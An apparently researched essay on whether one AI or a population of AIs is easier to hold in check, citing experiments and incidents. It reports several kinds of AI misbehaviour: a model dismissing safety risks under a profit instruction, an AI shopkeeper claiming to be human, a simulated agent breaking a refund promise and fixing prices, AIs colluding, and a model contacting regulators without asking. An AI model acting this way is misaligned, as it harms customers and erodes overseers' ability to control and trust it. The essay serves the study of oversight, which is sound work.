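"Ethics" in this study means following Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which is an unfair test for other companies' models. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own published rules, they found a gap in only some scenarios, including the loan case. Shen and colleagues show that a company can't assume its AI team is safe just because the model passed its tests when working alone. One clear example would be enough to show this, and they don't claim that every team is worse than a single agent.

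### What a profit instruction does

The bank in the loan case asked for something plainly objectionable, but most companies would simply tell their AI to make money. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So of MIT's business school tested how this instruction affects an AI that reviews safety documents.

He gave eight models from eight developers the same job at a fictional company that makes cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document and decided whether the board needed to know about it. In the first document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that four was below the company's threshold for telling the board. The second described a cluster of near-accidents on the night shift, which a manager attributed to better reporting. In the third, a product's eye-irritation score fell on the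 border between two legal categories.

Every model did this both with and without a short extra paragraph stating that the model's main objective was to maximise the company's profitability. The paragraph included warnings against both raising routine matters and failing to report serious ones, but no instruction to play down risks. Across 3,600 trials, the share of judgements that dismissed the risk was 6.8 percentage points higher with the paragraph. The models recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, down from 74.4% without it.

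The paragraph contained three sentences, so the warning about routine matters, rather than the objective, might have caused the change. So's second experiment, with four models, tested this by removing everything except the objective. A profit objective alone still raised the share of dismissals by 8.3 points, while an equally forceful instruction about safety hardly changed it.

Telling models to show "reasonable diligence" had an effect of 6.1 points, nearly as large as telling them to maximise profit, though this result could more easily be due to chance. The paper therefore treats diligence as a business objective like the others. But most general instructions may make a model more willing to accept a colleague's reassurance, whether or not they mention profit.

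The models mentioned the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the profit instruction. With the instruction, fewer of them argued that reporting the problem would be good for profits, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit (46%, compared with 56% without it), and more of them used profit as a reason to dismiss the risk.

The effect appears only in borderline cases because an instruction can change a decision only if it could go either way. According to So, every model reports an immediate fire hazard whatever its objective, though he gives no figures for such cases. With the eye-irritation document, most models accepted the expert's reassurance even without a profit instruction, so adding one could do little to make them more permissive.

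It's hard to say which answer is right in a borderline case. A board that hears about every minor accident may miss the serious ones, so reporting to it less often isn't always a mistake. The bigger concern is that the board wouldn't know that a sentence in the AI's instructions had affected what it heard. Patel's shareholders would have the same problem on a larger scale, since nearly everything they knew about the firm would come from its AIs.

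The instruction affected some models much more than others. It raised dismissals by more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but by almost nothing for models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model had more time to reason. All eight models are well behind those of late 2026, so the average is a poor guide to what companies use now. The differences between models are more useful, because they show that developers can largely prevent the problem.

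### Shops with AI managers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper called Claudius that ran a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then gave it newer models, better tools and two AI colleagues: Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and Clothius, which designed branded clothing.

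The business improved a lot, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But the chief executive, Seymour, may have made things worse. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It sometimes exchanged messages with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that Seymour had the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model.

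Patel's firm would have the same weakness. If copies of one AI fill every level of management, a manager is unlikely to notice a mistake that it would have made itself. Clothius was more useful than Seymour because it had a separate job. The most helpful change was a rule that Claudius must check costs and delivery times before it promised anything. Human companies use similar procedures to stop employees repeating old mistakes.

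Claudius still needed people to deliver goods and to rescue it from bad decisions. It offered an employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius and Seymour were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts.

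In 2026, Andon Labs gave AI managers physical premises to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, found painters, interviewed applicants and managed two human employees.

The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about half of that. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

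A Stockholm café managed by an AI called Mona had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café two weeks after Andon Labs handed it over, when publicity may have brought in many of the customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers without human help.

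In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) adds in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and needed a reminder. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so Luna was using its owner's power rather than its own.

These managers have mostly been too generous or too forgetful to be ruthless, but that may depend on their instructions. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business as a test for new models. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised a customer a refund that it never paid and persuaded competing agents to fix prices. Price-fixing is clearly misconduct, so a stronger instruction may have effects that So's milder one didn't. Opus 4.6 also seems to have detected that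 it was in a simulation, and it might have been more careful with real customers.

### Do human employees restrain companies?

Replacing employees with AI would be more dangerous if employees keep companies from doing worse things. The companies on which Shen and colleagues based their scenarios all had human staff. Countrywide, the model for the loan case, paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more. At Wells Fargo, employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. Some who called the bank's ethics line later said the bank had fired them for doing so. Volkswagen's engineers designed software to cheat emissions tests, and the cheating started to become known only when outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

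Such cases understate how much employees restrain companies, because nobody investigates a scheme that a company dropped after its staff objected. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the main financial regulator did. In health care, where informants can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. This suggests that many employees in other industries know about fraud and keep quiet. They have good reason to, since most whistleblowers whose names became public lost their jobs or had their duties changed.

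Employees can also refuse openly. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Skilled engineers could put pressure on Google because they were hard to replace, so workers whose jobs AI can do have much less of this power.

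Psychologists have found that whether people refuse orders depends heavily on what their colleagues do. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In one version, 26 out of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. But when someone else gave the shocks and the volunteer only helped with another part of the task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact numbers may not mean much.

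The last version closely resembles what happened in the AI consultancy, where agents with narrow jobs paid little attention to the harm. Dividing up the work seems to weaken people's sense of responsibility too. In the version with two rebels, one person's refusal encouraged others to refuse, whereas the AI team stopped emailing the agents who objected.

A single AI can be stricter than an ordinary employee. Opus 4.1 turned down the bank's request when it worked alone, although real lenders have found plenty of people to do similar work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model had access to email, was told to act boldly and discovered serious fraud. It sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists without asking anyone. Companies may not want to buy such an AI, especially since it could be wrong about the fraud.

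An employee whose colleagues stop answering can still go home and call a reporter, but an AI agent in an automated firm can contact outsiders only if the firm gives it a way to. A firm with something to hide would have good reason not to.

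## Is one AI or a population of AIs easier to hold in check?

If the AIs inside a company are unlikely to expose its wrongdoing, a court, a regulator or another AI outside the company has to keep it in check. A large population of AIs and a single AI each have advantages for oversight, but all of these advantages are weaker than they look. A large population seems to give people more chances to correct mistakes, and some of those AIs could resist a bad one. With a single AI, there would be no competitive race and less doubt about which AI had caused any harm.

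### Chances to correct a mistake

When there are many AIs, a mistake usually affects one model or one company, and developers can try to fix it in the next version. Teams of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, behaved far better than teams of Opus 4.1.

Bostrom makes a similar point about states. If a state ruins its economy, rivals may overtake it and its people may leave. Inventions from abroad may help it recover, and its citizens can see that other countries do better. A singleton has no "abroad", so people living under a bad one would have none of these remedies. A good singleton could reduce the danger of going wrong by keeping a variety of societies within it, but a bad one would have little reason to, and advanced surveillance might let it last forever.

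The main objection to relying on one AI is that its developers would have to get its goals right before it became too powerful to correct, and they could never have tested an AI in that position. But some mistakes with many AIs are also irreversible. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people around the world have copied it.

### Could other AIs stop a bad one?

Suppose that each AI has a 10% chance of having harmful goals, independently of the others. A world that depends on one AI then has a 10% chance of disaster. With ten equally strong AIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is harmful, but only about one chance in 7,000 that most of them are. Ten AIs are therefore much safer than one if the majority can restrain the rest, as coalitions restrain a leading power, but much more dangerous if one AI can do irreparable damage alone, for instance by releasing an engineered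 virus.

If all ten AIs share the same flaw or none of them has it, the risk is 10% again and the extra AIs give no protection. Real AIs seem to be somewhere between these extremes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. For example, if five independent programs are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right 94% of the time. With less than half of that gain, the majority would be right less than about 87% of the time.

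Buying AIs from different companies may not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so the problem could grow as models improve. An attacker might then need only one trick to disable most of the defending AIs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports growing evidence of such shared weaknesses. People might not notice them in time, because AIs that make the same mistake also agree with each other, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that this agreement can look like reliability.

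AIs could also collude. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by watching the market, without communicating. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated even though they ran in separate sandboxes. Collusion should be harder among AIs with different aims, because any of them might gain by exposing the others. The argument for having many AIs therefore depends on their being different from one another, and a million copies of one model would add little protection.

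Millidge points out that, even if the AIs are different enough to restrain each other, the measures that stop a bad AI from dominating also stop a good one from removing bad rivals. Strong computer security, for example, protects every laboratory, including one training a dangerous AI. Someone who expects a dominant AI to be bad also has a reason to join the race, even without any hope of winning, because a close rival leaves the leader less time to take over. But joining the race could also tempt every developer to take less care, so this is a risky way to prevent a singleton.

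### Pressure from competition

The best argument for one AI is that it would have no rivals to race against. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races and stop competition from favouring harmful traits. Developers would also have only one system to align. With many AIs, developers would have to check how the AIs behaved together as well, since a team of well-behaved agents can behave worse than a single agent.

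Careful developers can lose customers in a market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers who can't judge its safety may choose a cheaper rival. They suggest safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but accept that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

However, a singleton would end the race only after somebody had won it, and the race to build one could be the fiercest of all. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, warns that governments might attack first if they believed a rival was about to take over, and that ruthless people would compete to control such a powerful organisation. The post adds that centralised rule has historically gone with totalitarianism, but those states had neighbours, so they are only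 a rough guide to a singleton.

The same post suggests that many AIs could avoid harmful races by making agreements that people can't. If two AIs could read each other's code, each could check that the other would keep its word before signing. This might allow companies or governments to slow down together. But it might also help AIs collude against people, because collusion also requires trust.

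### Knowing who is responsible

If there were only one powerful AI, investigators would know which AI had caused harm, though they might still have to find out whether its developer or a user was to blame. With a swarm, the copy that caused the harm may have stopped running months before anyone investigates. Arbel and colleagues expect some people to deliberately make agents hard to trace because they might be liable for them.

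Knowing which AI is responsible is useful only if somebody can act on it. A singleton might be easy to identify but impossible to punish. Courts could shut down or fine most members of a swarm if they could find them, so better identification would help much more with a swarm.

### Which restraints on companies would transfer?

Governments restrain companies in at least six ways, and each relies on features that most companies have. None of the six would work on a singleton, because by definition nobody can overrule it. The table therefore compares a swarm with one powerful AI that is still weaker than the state.

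| Restraint | What it relies on | Does one AI have this? | Does a swarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A fixed identity and assets that courts can seize | Identity yes, assets usually through its owner | Often neither |
| Audit | Independent records and auditors | Yes, if outsiders keep the records | Less often, because similar AIs may check each other |
| Licensing | A fixed identity and a regulator that can refuse entry | Yes | For each model, but not for the group |
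| Disclosure | Officers whom the state can punish for lying | Only the people behind it | Only if someone can trace its owners |
| Antitrust | Separate firms with separate interests | No | Only if the agents' goals differ |
| Dissolution | An organisation that nobody can copy | Only if the state can reach every copy | Rarely |

American courts have held companies criminally liable for their employees' acts since 1909. A fine would deter an AI only if it obstructed the goals of whatever caused the harm. Copies of an AI that share a goal could evade such a penalty. Arbel and colleagues compare them to twins who care only that one of them succeeds, so either would gladly confess to the other's crimes and give her sister her money before a court could seize it. A court would have to penalise such copies together.

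A-corps could make this possible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that fining one could bankrupt a whole group of agents, but it finds gaps in the idea, so it also suggests considering direct liability for users. This seems wise, because people are still the only ones a court can send to prison.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited, so that auditors had less to lose by reporting problems. An AI auditor has no fees to protect, but it could still be biased. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research showing that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. A sensible rule would therefore forbid a model from auditing its own copies. It should probably also require evidence that the auditor makes different mistakes from the model it audits, since models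 from different developers may still make the same ones.

Licensing could work better for AI than for people in one respect. A regulator has to examine every doctor separately, but one set of tests could cover a million identical copies of a medical AI. The tests would be less informative about copies with different instructions or copies working in a team, so the regulator would have to license both the model and how a hospital uses it.

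American chief executives must personally certify their company's accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, still requires directors to be human, so these companies have someone to punish. But an executive who signs a report written by AI may not know it is false, and the threat of prison then has much less effect.

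Antitrust law would be the most direct way to stop one AI from outgrowing the rest, but breaking up an AI might create less competition than breaking up a company. When the Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, the same shareholders at first owned all of them, so the new companies had little reason to compete hard. Thirty-four copies of one AI with the same hidden goal would have even less reason. Collusion would also be hard to prove. American law generally punishes rivals for agreeing to fix prices, not for reaching the same high price separately, and algorithms may be able to reach such prices without any agreement.

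When a court dissolves a company, the staff scatter and nobody can rebuild it exactly, but anyone who has saved an AI's weights can start it again. The threat of shutdown may also fail to deter a swarm, since copies with a shared goal lose little when one of them stops.

A court could instead order a developer to stop running its model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, discusses a bill with a maximum fine of around $20 million a day. He thinks a developer could easily afford to pay this to avoid withdrawing its model, so the power to order a halt matters more than the fine. Such an order couldn't stop an open-weight model, because thousands of people might be running it on their own computers.

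### What existing law covers

Most AI law now in force imposes duties on the people and companies behind an AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Developers must also report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives them to evade safety controls. Arbel and colleagues object that the law doesn't specify how to attribute an escape when a system consists of millions of copies. The EU's AI Act has imposed similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

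Other laws deal with harm more directly. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that they aren't liable because it acted autonomously, but a victim still has to find the right person to sue. An older Californian law forbids people to use bots that pose as humans to mislead others into buying something or voting a certain way. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove negligence, but the rules exempt free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

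These laws work quite well for a single AI with a known developer, but less well for a swarm of modified copies run by many small companies and private users.

### Beyond the leading laboratories

RAND, an American research organisation, argued in October 2026 that governments focus too much on the few laboratories that build the most advanced models. Millions of other models and agents are already in use, and they spread faster than any government can track. Even an AI of ordinary intelligence can have great effects, because people can copy it cheaply, adapt it to many purposes, and give it speed and memory that no person has.

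RAND also claims that these AIs together already form a distributed superintelligence, because they achieve things that no single model can. This seems exaggerated, since a group can do more than any of its members without being superintelligent, and the evidence that teams of agents outperform single ones is mixed. But the case for broader rules doesn't depend on this claim. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a rule that covers only the leading laboratories may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by just a few months.

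That delay could still be valuable, for example if companies used it to repair their software. A handful of laboratories is also much easier to inspect than millions of users. Governments could reach more of the population by enforcing the law, as Arbel and colleagues suggest, through services that nearly every agent needs, such as computing power and access to large markets. This wouldn't work for a small model running on somebody's laptop, so the most realistic aim is to keep unregistered agents poor and small.

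### A market with rules

Tomašev and colleagues propose a more ambitious way to govern a population of agents. Agents would trade inside controlled markets, separated from the open internet and the financial system. To enter, each agent and any agents it created would need a permanent digital identity tied to a legally identified owner. Each agent would build up a reputation, and a serious breach of trust could get it excluded. The market could also slow or halt trading automatically if activity became dangerous.

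Agents that took on risky work would deposit money and lose it if an independent checker found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposits might have to be large. If an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the deposit must exceed $200,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Small operators might not be able to afford that, so a few rich ones could end up controlling the market. That concentration would conflict with another part of the proposal, which would tax or investigate any agent, owner or group that gathers too much computing power or influence.

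If a group of agents caused harm, the law could hold the group itself liable, as it does a company. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate safeguards.

Tomašev and colleagues think a market of AI agents might be easier to govern than a single general AI, because regulators could observe and regulate how the agents interact instead of trying to understand one opaque mind. This is plausible for agents that stay in the market, but agents are useful because they affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so also lets them cause harm there. People could approve the most important actions, but the agents might overwhelm them with requests or manipulate them.

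Somebody would also have to run the market's register, judge disputes and order emergency stops. Whoever controlled these functions could exclude rivals or let dangerous agents through, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AIs themselves, might capture them. A well-governed population of AIs could therefore have a single point of failure, much like a singleton. The researchers want several independent bodies to have the power to intervene, which would make capture harder. But if those bodies had to agree before intervening, an emergency stop could take longer, and the agents would be acting much faster than any committee.
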